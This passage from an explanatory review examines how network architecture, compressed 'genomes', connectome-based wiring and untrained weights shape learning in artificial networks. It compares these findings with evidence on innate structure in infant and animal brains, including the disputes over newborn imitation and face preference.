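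Other starting weights do more than set a suitable scale. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) applied the same shuffling test to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. On two tasks, including addition, shuffling removed much of the benefit of pretraining, so the arrangement of the weights was helping the networks learn. Bencomo and colleagues cite a clearer case. A network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed about 20,000.

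The difference probably comes from what each method optimises. Meta-learning selects for performance after learning, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues selected for performance before it.

### What carries over to a new task

A new task is a better test of bias than more practice on the old one. Shuvaev and colleagues first tried Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. Networks that started from the compressed digit weights learned somewhat more slowly than networks with random weights, as though they had to unlearn the digits first. The researchers suspected both datasets were too simple to require general image features.

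Results were better with CIFAR-10, where the new task was to recognise house numbers in street photographs. A network with random initial weights needed about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while one that started with uncompressed CIFAR-10 weights needed only one. Weights from the g-networks worked equally well, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. Training on cars and cats does not teach a network to name digits, so the benefit was faster learning rather than better performance at the start.

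Most of what carried over was in the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 epochs and the uncompressed version in 4.8. When they transferred only the last two layers, learning was slower than when starting from random weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) likewise found that lower layers hold more general features. Shuvaev and colleagues see a parallel in animals, whose early visual systems are similar across species while later stages are more specialised.

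The first layer may not need to start with trained weights. In *Transfusion*, networks whose first layer began as Gabor filters trained just as well as networks whose first layer came from pretraining. Gabor filters are striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle and scale. A short formula generates them, so here a compact rule speeds up learning.

Compression also helped the simulated cheetah adapt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network ran badly at first but improved within several hundred episodes. The uncompressed network learned much more slowly because the tumbling and sliding it had learned no longer worked, and it had to unlearn them. The learning curves come from only four training runs, but the result fits the idea that a small genome favours simple solutions that still work when conditions change.

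### Inheritance without learned weights

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their version of evolution is unrealistic in two ways. It is Lamarckian, because each generation's trained weights reshape the genome and offspring inherit what their parents learned. It also uses backpropagation, whereas natural selection depends only on the successes and failures of individuals. They argue that the net effect is still similar to Darwinian evolution and describe their algorithm as an implementation of the Baldwin effect.

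The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning on evolution, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney divides it into two parts: learning can speed up evolution, and in a stable environment selection then tends to replace learned behaviour with instinct. In Turney's example, animals learn to stretch their necks to reach leaves. Their young inherit the ability to stretch, not longer necks, but stretching keeps the population alive long enough for longer necks to evolve.

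The switch-setting simulation described earlier showed both parts, but the second was weaker. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) noticed very little selection pressure to fix the last few connections genetically, because a few trials were almost always enough to learn them. Evolution can therefore leave some details to learning even when the environment never changes.

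Hinton and Nowlan also identified a computational obstacle to Lamarckian inheritance. To write a learned skill back into the genes, an organism would have to work backward through development to find which genetic changes would produce the new wiring. Refitting the g-network does this, but it is feasible only because the g-network, unlike an embryo, is a simple function through which backpropagation can run. The compression experiments therefore show that compact genomes exist for these tasks, but not that natural selection could find them.

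Some evidence suggests that selection, given enough time, could produce good networks without passing on learned weights. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* compared evolution with and without this inheritance in small networks. Passing on learned weights produced good networks sooner but was more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. Without it, evolution took many more generations to reach similar accuracy.

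Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained each network in a generation briefly on a task and selected those that performed best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before that training, with a little random noise added, rather than the learned weights. Selection therefore favoured weights from which a network learned well, whether or not they were useful before training.

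One of the tasks was to learn the attributes of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this before training than the first generation had been, but they needed only 148 epochs to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, where compressed networks performed better before training but learned no faster. But evolving the networks took 40 million epochs of training, since each of the 4,000 generations had 100 networks that trained for 100 epochs each.

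The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews and called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the offspring inherit the complete set of weights, so nothing passes through a genomic bottleneck. The other pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan had already modelled evolution in which offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, and that the algorithm closely resembles existing meta-learning methods. This reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on settings such as the 100 epochs of training per generation.

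The most serious gap is the lack of a control with randomly chosen parents, which would show how much of the tenfold speed-up comes from selection. The first reviewer asked about selection's contribution, and the paper's settings suggest that random noise could also matter. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would spread them to about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63, which is several times their original range. The shuffling experiments showed that the size of the weights can change how fast a network learns. Larger weights might also explain why the evolved networks separated all the plants and animals at once, while ordinary networks learn broad categories first.

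### Repeated modules and simulated growth

Wiring rules can probably be especially compact when a network repeats the same parts. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. One task was to determine whether the last n digits in a stream of binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Each time the network learned the task for one value of n, the researchers added another copy of the module for the next value.

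The modules had the same internal wiring, but the connections between them differed. With 80 neurons per module, training those connections directly added 6,400 weights for every new module. A g-network that took the indices of the two neurons and the module as input could generate all these weights, and its size stayed almost constant as the chain grew. The networks it produced solved equally difficult tasks. With smaller modules, random noise in the connections also harmed their performance less.

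This study shows how short a working description can be, but it does not test what the network can do before it learns. Training sent the error signal directly into the g-network and adjusted the output connections at the same time. Some g-networks also took a long time to start improving, depending on their initial weights. This was much less of a problem with direct training.

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew their networks, which is closer to biology than compressing trained weights or copying real connectomes, as other researchers have done. A genome of 54 numbers controls how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide or turn into neurons, and how axons follow the chemicals. Growth starts from one cell on a small grid, and the same genome always produces the same network.

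The researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes, with no selection or training, and tested how long each could balance a pole on a moving cart. About 4.7% were competent, meaning they averaged at least 200 of a possible 500 steps. For comparison, the researchers randomly wired 11,810 networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent ones. Only 65 of these were competent. The paper reports this difference as an 8.4-fold advantage for simulated growth.

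Learning did little for poorly wired networks. The researchers let connections change according to the activity of the neurons at each end, and chose the best settings for each network. The weakest networks gained an average of 2 steps, while those that averaged 350 to 450 steps before learning gained about 61. But this learning rule didn't use information about success or failure, so backpropagation might have made many of the weak networks perform well.

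The advantage over random wiring is too large to be due to chance, even with only 65 competent networks in one group. But the researchers did not compare simulated growth with other compact encodings, which might do just as well. A bigger problem is that the weights also differed between the two groups. In the grown networks, connections between distant neurons were weaker, while the random networks had weights drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 1. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the wiring pattern from that of the weights.

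## How much does the wiring pattern itself contribute?

Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of a network's wiring pattern from the effect of its weights. One is to leave the weights at random values and test what the network does without training. The other is to copy the connections of a real brain, train the resulting network on a task, and compare it with networks that have shuffled or random connections.

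### Comparing an untrained network with a brain

To compare a network with a brain, researchers first show the same images to the network and to a person or monkey. The brain data may come from electrodes that record single neurons, or from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

One method, the encoding model, predicts the brain's responses from the network's. For each voxel, researchers fit a weighted sum of the units' outputs to the voxel's responses to some of the images. They then test how well this sum predicts its responses to the remaining images. Even when the network is untrained, researchers still fit the sum to brain data, and a wider network gives them more outputs to combine.

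Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without such fitting. Researchers calculate how much the network's responses differ between each pair of images, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two lists of differences. For 720 images, each list has 720 × 719 / 2 = 258,840 entries.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare AlexNet, a convolutional network, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to whole objects. They concluded that AlexNet's architecture contributed more than its learned weights to its resemblance to IT.

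Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University compared architectures more systematically in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built dozens of untrained networks of three kinds: fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. They widened the last layer of each network by orders of magnitude, then fitted encoding models to recordings from monkeys and fMRI data from people.

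Extra width helped convolutional networks far more than the other two kinds, which improved a little. In some comparisons with monkey IT, the best convolutional networks rivalled an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In people, they came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in later areas.

Two further experiments showed what the convolutional networks depended on. When the researchers removed the units' non-linear function, performance dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped, because extra random features were then only new mixtures of the same pixels. Performance also fell when they scrambled the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a patch. The networks therefore also depended on locality, one of the two assumptions behind the sliding filter.

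Researchers can also search for an architecture that matches the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* did this with an evolutionary algorithm. With random weights, the resulting networks matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did, on both RSA and a fitted comparison. But the algorithm selected architectures by their match to brain data, so this outer loop put information about the brain into the architectures, though their weights contain none.

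### Why resemblance is weak evidence of ability

A very simple model may match early visual cortex as well as an untrained network does. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared a small convolutional network with fMRI data from three people who had seen 720 photographs. In V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, the untrained network had a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.053, against 0.022 for the same network after training. The untrained network classified 10% of test images correctly, which is chance level, and the trained one classified 75%. But a model that used only a single brightness value for each photograph scored 0.054. The untrained network's advantage over the trained one also disappeared when the photographs had the same low resolution as the training images.

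Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, later traced the untrained network's advantage to a choice in the data analysis. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. If an analysis leaves this shared profile in the data, RSA mostly measures how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. Across 28 analyses of the original data, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one was clearly ahead in nine, and 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network was not clearly ahead in any of the 28 analyses under the standard normalisation.

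The trained network scored highest with encoding models in both datasets, but a baseline that used only brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks. In the second dataset, the networks reached only 10–15% of a conservative estimate of the best possible score.

This does not overturn the Johns Hopkins result, because Kazemian and colleagues used much wider networks and did not rely on RSA. But it means that a good match in early visual cortex is weak evidence that a network and a brain process images in the same way. Later areas are a harder test. In LOC, an area that responds to objects, Leutenegger's trained network scored higher than the untrained one (0.008 versus −0.003), though both scores were tiny. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* likewise finds that sufficiently complex random-weight networks predict responses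 in early visual areas but not late ones.

In *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex*, trained speech-recognition networks predicted auditory neurons' responses better than untrained networks did almost everywhere. The difference was much smaller when the input was a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, than when it was the raw sound wave. A network that receives the raw wave probably has to learn something like a spectrogram, which random weights cannot provide, so building in that one processing step can replace a good deal of learning.

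A network whose responses closely match the brain's may still perform poorly at useful tasks. ScienceBlog reports that Kazemian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of their best untrained network, and that it was far worse at labelling scenes than one that used the trained AlexNet. Encoding models and RSA test whether a network's responses vary with the images as the brain's do. To recognise something, a network also has to ignore most of the variation between images. Two photographs of the same dog, one in sunlight and one in shade, differ greatly in brightness and contrast. These differences help a model predict V1 responses but are irrelevant to identifying the dog.

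### Units that respond to faces or numbers

Individual units in untrained networks can also resemble particular neurons. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. At the researchers' threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone would produce at most about 43 such units.

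The controls exclude several simple explanations. The researchers matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. The units responded less to faces cut into rearranged patches and to images that kept a face's texture but lost its layout, so they were not just detecting an eye or a patch of skin. They also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, so the researchers had not simply picked units that happened to respond to the original set. Varying the spread of the random weights between 5% and 200% of its usual value made little difference.

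An earlier version of this work, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), shuffled AlexNet's weights instead of drawing new ones. Shuffling can preserve a useful range of values left by training, as the experiments with compressed digit networks showed. The 2021 study avoided this problem by drawing its weights from a standard random distribution.

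But the controls don't show that the units are specialised for faces. Scrambling a face destroys its whole layout, including any broad pattern of light and dark that a random combination of filters might match. In one analysis, Baek and colleagues counted 772 units selective for horns and 465 for faces. They also found selective units for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet categories, including a flower called the gazania, which brains presumably did not evolve to detect. The researchers suggest that objects with simple, distinctive shapes are more likely to have selective units.

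The result weakens one argument for detailed innate knowledge. An animal could have face-selective neurons before it has seen a face even if its genome does not encode a template of a face, because a suitable architecture with random connections could produce them. The result does not show that real brains develop them this way, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that convolution is not biologically realistic.

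The face-selective units also could not detect faces without a classifier trained on labelled pictures to read their responses. A classifier that used only units selective for other objects performed about as well. Training the whole network on images without recognisable faces weakened its face selectivity. Adding faces to the training images made the selectivity sharper than in the untrained network, although fewer units had it.

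Research on number has produced similar findings. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how an earlier study identified number-selective units in a trained network. A unit qualified if its response changed significantly with the number of objects but not between sets of images that differed in other ways. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 qualified. However, a unit that responds slightly to something else, such as the total area of the dots, can still qualify, because an effect can exist without being statistically significant.

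Untrained networks also have number-selective units, but these differ from the brain's number-selective neurons. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found that the units' preferred numbers were concentrated at the two ends of the range, which suggests that many units just respond more, or less, as the number of dots increases. The preferred numbers of real neurons are spread more evenly across the middle of the range.

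According to *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, networks with only basic filters for fine detail can compare numbers of dots very well, perhaps because more dots usually mean more edges. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), pretraining on photographs gave AlexNet only a small advantage in basic number comparisons. Pretraining helped more when the network had to compare proportions while different cues to quantity conflicted. As with faces, the architecture provided a rough sensitivity that learning made more reliable.

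### A controller wired like a fly's brain

Researchers can use untrained networks to test general features of an architecture, such as locality, and a connectome to test a particular wiring pattern. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain to build FlyGM, a model that controls a simulated fly.

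Each neuron in FlyGM has a state of 32 numbers. Sensory information enters through the neurons that receive it in a real fly, passes along the mapped connections, and leaves through the brain's output neurons. The strength of a connection is the number of excitatory synapses minus the number of inhibitory ones, and training never changes it. Training instead adjusts the input and output stages, a shared rule for updating the neurons, and a few numbers for each neuron that stand for properties such as excitability.

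FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning. It learned to start walking, walk straight, turn and fly. For walking and turning, the researchers compared it with three alternatives that went through the same training:

- a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners
- a random network with the same total numbers of neurons and connections
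- a standard layered network with more parameters than FlyGM.

The connections in the rewired and random networks all had a strength of one, so the fairest comparison is with a version of FlyGM whose connections were also equally strong, which the researchers tested separately. The table shows the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees. The sharp turn was at about 400 degrees per second.

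| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM with equal connections | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Standard layered network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

On the straight path, the wiring pattern explains all of FlyGM's advantage over the rewired network, since adding the real connection strengths made no difference. On the sharp turn, the pattern explains about half of the advantage, reducing the error from 13.6 degrees to 11.0, and the strengths explain the rest, reducing it to 8.3. Much of the random network's failure on the turn came from losing the fly's mixture of highly and sparsely connected neurons. Restoring only the number of connections per neuron, as in the rewired network, reduced the error from 125 degrees to 13.6.

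FlyGM also learned to imitate the expert in fewer training steps than any of the alternatives. The comparison with the standard network is harder to interpret because the expert was itself a standard network of the same size, with four layers of 512 units. Such networks can clearly control the fly, so the standard network's larger error probably reflects this training procedure more than any lack of capacity. Jin and colleagues also report much lower rewards for five common kinds of graph network, but memory limits restricted these to 4 to 16 numbers per neuron instead of 32.

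The brain's connectome does not include the nerve cord, which contains most of the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs and wings, so FlyGM's trained output stage has to coordinate them instead. In flight, FlyGM only adjusts a built-in wing-beat pattern. FlyGM also takes longer to compute each step and needs more memory than a standard network. Because every version was trained, the experiment shows how wiring affects learning, but not whether the fly's wiring can produce walking without training.

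Other researchers have built connectome-based models of smaller systems. Jin and colleagues mention models that predict activity in the fly's visual system, models of its feeding and grooming circuits, and a simulation of the worm's brain, body and surroundings. Some of this work suggests that a wiring diagram alone does not determine what a network does. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) note in their review of this work, *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, that the same connections can be compatible with several patterns of activity unless other measurements narrow the choice.

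### Adding features of the mouse's cortex separately

Shakiba and colleagues therefore combined anatomy with recorded activity, using the positions, connections and responses of the same neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Their main networks had 312 units, one for each neuron in a small region. The networks were recurrent, meaning that the units' outputs return as inputs at the next time step, so the network can retain information over time.

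The networks learned three tasks. In the inference task, a network saw a goal and, after a delay, had to choose which of two directions led towards it. In the perceptual task, it judged which of two noisy signals was stronger. In the go/no-go task, it remembered for ten steps whether to respond. Each version had 20 training runs.

The researchers could add three features separately. The first was the starting weights, which they calculated from random positive values and the correlations between neurons' recorded activity. The others were distance and communicability, a measure of how easily signals can travel between two units by all possible routes. These entered through a penalty on the weights, so that training minimised

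task error + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ| Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, Cᵢⱼ is their communicability and λ is the strength of the penalty. Distances came either from the neurons' real positions or from an artificial grid.

| Starting weights | Distances | Communicability | Inference | Perceptual | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | no | 63% | about 50% | about 50% |
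| Standard | real | no | 79% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | grid | yes | 62% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | real | yes | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| From activity | real | yes | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| From activity, permuted | real | yes | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| From activity, resampled | real | yes | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |

Starting weights derived from activity helped most overall. On the perceptual task, 87% is close to the maximum, because one of the five difficulty levels gives no evidence for either answer. If the levels are equally common, the best possible score is 90%. Real positions helped networks with standard starting weights but made no significant difference with activity-derived ones. On the go/no-go task, a network with real distances and communicability did as well with standard starting weights as with activity-derived ones. Smaller networks based on two other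 sets of neurons gave broadly similar results.

The last two rows of the table are difficult to reconcile. Permuting the activity-derived weights did not reduce performance, which suggests that their arrangement is unimportant. But replacing them with new values drawn from the same distribution reduced performance to chance on two tasks, which suggests that the arrangement is essential. Both results make sense if permutation only reassigned whole neurons to different positions and left the relationships between their weights intact. The paper describes the procedure in two ways. One fits this explanation, while the other suggests that individual weights moved between pairs of neurons, which would make the two results contradictory.

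Multiplying each weight by a distance and a communicability value changes the total size of the penalty as well as its pattern, but λ was 0.3 in every version. The plain network may therefore have had a much stronger penalty than the others. It scored no better than chance on the go/no-go task, a simple task that requires remembering one of two signals for ten steps, so the training set-up may have handicapped it. Some of the apparent benefit of real positions could also come from the real layout and the grid having different average distances.

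The study provides little evidence about the mouse's wiring pattern, because none of the networks copied the map of which neurons connect to which. The mapped connections affected only some versions, which were trained to match the real tissue's overall distribution of communicability. With standard starting weights and real positions, adding this constraint left the inference score at 76% and the other two scores at chance, no better than distance alone.

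### Separating innate wiring from experience

Starting weights derived from an adult mouse's activity may contain learned information. The recordings cover less than two hours, during which the mouse watched film clips and synthetic patterns. Two neurons can be active together because they are connected or because both respond to the same moving edge on the screen. Experience had also changed the connections, since vision early in life shapes the visual cortex. Giving these weights to a new network is therefore closer to transfer learning than to genetic inheritance.

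The fly's connectome also came from an adult, so experience could have altered the number of synapses in each connection. These numbers accounted for about half of FlyGM's advantage over the rewired network on the sharp turn. The pattern of connections is more likely to be innate, because fly neurons fall into types that recur from one brain to another. But the rewiring control shows only that it matters which neurons connect, given how many connections each has, and not how precisely development has to specify them. A useful further control would shuffle connections while preserving how many there are between each pair of cell types. If that network performed as well as FlyGM, wiring rules for cell types would be enough, and a genome could encode those more easily.

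It is also unclear whether these wiring patterns are inductive biases in the narrow sense. FlyGM and the mouse-based networks reached better results with the same training, but the researchers tested them on the same kinds of task used in training. The wiring might favour solutions that generalise well, or it might just make training easier. Tests on unfamiliar tasks would help distinguish these explanations. For the mouse-based networks, setting the starting weights from activity recorded before the mouse's eyes first open would also remove the influence of visual experience on those weights.

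## What is already in place in the human brain at birth?

Learning starts before birth, so an ability that a newborn already has may not be innate. Babies pick up some of the structure of their mother's language in the womb, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025), and they keep learning quickly after birth. For example, *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) reports that newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's. They must have learned this preference, since a genome could not specify what one particular woman looks like. Byrnes points out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that by three months, an infant has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

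Another difficulty is that a useful behaviour may not come from the cortex. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, has its own circuits for processing sights and sounds and for moving the body. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the animal run away. Byrnes cites the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over only gradually, during the first year and beyond. They think researchers often credit the cortex with things the brainstem does. A capable newborn could therefore have a cortex that has yet to learn anything useful, which is what Byrnes believes.

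Evidence of innate structure can also mean different things. A newborn's brain might already contain representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for something in the world, such as a face. It might contain only large-scale wiring that guides later learning, for instance by sending signals from the eyes to one region and from the ears to another. Or a region might have a general learning mechanism that adapts to whatever input it receives. These possibilities are compatible, and which of them hold may vary between parts of the brain.

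### The dispute over newborn imitation

In 1977, the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies in their first weeks copy adults' gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. Babies cannot see their own faces, so to imitate a facial gesture, a newborn would need a fairly sophisticated innate representation that links the sight of someone else's movement to the commands that produce the same movement in its own muscles.

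Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) recruited 106 infants for *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. Each infant saw 11 displays for a minute each. Nine were gestures or sounds made by an adult, and two were objects that moved in a similar way, a spoon that poked out of a tube and a box that opened. The researchers could therefore compare how often infants stuck out their tongues when an adult did so with how often they did it during the other ten displays.

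The babies stuck out their tongues more often when the adult stuck out her tongue than in response to the objects, hand gestures or vocal sounds. But they did so about as often when she opened her mouth, smiled or made a sad face. They didn't specifically imitate any of the other gestures either. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, and in 14 of these 36 cases babies produced a gesture significantly more often in response to the matching display than to at least one other display. They never produced a gesture significantly more often in response to the matching display than to each of the ten others. An experiment that compared the matching display with only one other could easily have found imitation if the other display happened to get a weak response.

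Beating all ten comparisons is a demanding test, however, and infants with a weak but real tendency to imitate could fail it by chance. Only 64 infants were awake and calm enough to be included in the analysis across all four ages. In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) listed 11 flaws in the design, including a procedure long enough to tire a newborn. They also reanalysed the data and found significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. The same data can support both conclusions partly because the babies did respond more to the tongue than to most of the other displays. The two sides disagree over whether this is enough to count as imitation.

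*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns but did not settle whether newborns imitate. The average effect was sizeable, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but results varied greatly from study to study. None of the 13 differences in method examined explained the variation, but the lead researcher's institution did. Davis and colleagues, who include several members of Oostenbroek's team, suggest that some laboratories may do something right that nobody has identified. Alternatively, the effect may not exist, and some researchers may have had too much freedom in how they collected and analysed their data.

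Some recent positive results are stronger evidence of imitation than others. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns within 72 hours of birth, using scorers who did not know which gesture the baby had seen, and found that babies stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at an open mouth. Oostenbroek and colleagues found the same difference at 1 and 9 weeks, but the babies did not stick out their tongues more at a tongue than at a happy face. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, report that 42 newborns up to three days old imitated finger gestures and a head tilt as well as tongue protrusion. If other laboratories can repeat the result, the finger gestures will be hard to explain as just excitement at a moving face.

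Results from other primates are also unclear. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022) describes an experiment in which 21 infant macaques imitated two of six gestures at three days old, but not at one, seven or fourteen days. A later reanalysis of data from 163 infant macaques found no support for imitation.

A simpler explanation for the human results is that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting. Byrnes notes that flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. All these experiments also measured only behaviour, so even clear evidence of imitation would not show whether the cortex was responsible. The evidence is too inconsistent to support an innate link between seeing a gesture and making it.

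### A preference for faces

Evidence that newborns are drawn to faces is much stronger. They also prefer simple patterns that resemble a face, such as three shapes placed where the eyes and mouth would be. By three months, infants still prefer faces but no longer prefer these patterns, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* (2020) reports that newly hatched chicks prefer face-like patterns too. It also reports that newborns with a family history of autism favoured upside-down faces instead, which suggests that inherited factors affect the preference.

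In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed an explanation with two systems, which *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) calls Conspec and Conlearn. Conspec is a crude detector below the cortex that responds to the blurred layout of a face and makes the baby look at it. Conlearn, in the cortex, learns to recognise faces from the images Conspec helps to select. On this theory, the brain has a ready-made but very simple representation of a face. Its main function is to select input for a more powerful learner, much as the simple left-or-right circuit in Chu and colleagues' model trained a network to locate sounds.

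Other researchers doubt that the preference evolved for faces. It could be a side effect of how the newborn visual system works, for example if it responds more strongly to any pattern with more detail in its upper half. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* mentions a proposal that face preferences result from how vision with two eyes develops. The untrained networks described earlier also had units that responded selectively to faces, although nobody had designed them to. Whichever explanation is right, the baby will see more faces, so its cortex will have more opportunity to learn from them.

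It is less clear whether the cortex responds selectively to faces at birth. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment that used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, on babies one to four days old. Face-like patterns produced a distinctive response, and the researchers calculated that some of it came from the cortex. But EEG locates the source of a signal only roughly, and a four-day-old has already spent many hours near faces. Brain scans of one-month-old monkeys showed only a broad response to faces, with no regions that specialised in them.

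Researchers cannot keep a baby from seeing faces, but they have done this with monkeys. Yoichi Sugita raised infant macaques for between six months and two years with caregivers who hid their faces. When the monkeys first saw pictures of faces, they preferred them to pictures of other objects. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues later raised macaques in a similar way, but their monkeys did not look preferentially at faces. Brain scans showed that these monkeys lacked the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces, though they had patches for other categories and a normal map of the visual field.

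The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the preference for faces is innate in macaques. But the Harvard scans are good evidence that specialised face patches need experience of faces to form or to survive. They suggest that the map of the visual field is part of the large-scale wiring, and that the cortex develops more specialised regions on top of this map in response to what the animal sees.

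### Visual categories at two months

Functional MRI locates brain activity more precisely than EEG, but babies have to lie still in a scanner, preferably awake. In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017), researchers tested 17 infants aged three to eight months and got usable data from nine. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more strongly to faces or natural scenes, in roughly the same places as in adults. However, even the youngest had been looking at faces for about three months.

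O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned younger babies and far more of them. Their main analysis used 101 infants at about two months, 44 at about nine months and 17 adults. The researchers used three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts. They left out human faces because people may have special mechanisms for them. They compared the groups with representational similarity analysis, using all 630 pairs of the 36 pictures.

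The table shows correlations for three regions: early visual cortex, the ventral region (on the underside of the brain), where adults represent categories, and a lateral region (on the side) that responds to objects in adults. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex: similarity to adults | 0.79 | 0.79 | – |
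| Ventral region: similarity to adults | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
| Ventral region: separation of animate from inanimate things | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Lateral region: similarity to adults | 0.12 | 0.30 | – |
| Lateral region: consistency between two halves of the group | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

In two-month-old infants, the ventral region already responded more similarly to pictures from the same category than to pictures from different ones. It also separated animate from inanimate things, though weakly. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for size, colour, elongation and compactness. They did not control for every visual feature, so some of the apparent categories could reflect shared textures or shapes, such as those common to cats.

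The lateral region had no consistent response pattern at two months. Poor data are an unlikely explanation, because its signal was about as clean as that of early visual cortex. The ventral region represented categories at this age, even though the lateral region is an earlier stage of object processing. This is evidence against a simple theory in which each stage of the visual system must mature before the next can develop.

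The researchers also compared the babies' brain responses with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network. A trained AlexNet matched the babies' responses better than an untrained one. This shows that the babies' responses involve features that a network can learn from photographs. It doesn't show that the babies learned these features, since evolution could have produced similar ones.

O'Doherty and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In favour of innate structure, they point out that two-month-olds have blurred vision and poor colour vision and have had little time to learn. But two months provides a fair amount of experience by the standards of machine learning. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) estimate in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 200,000 in two months.

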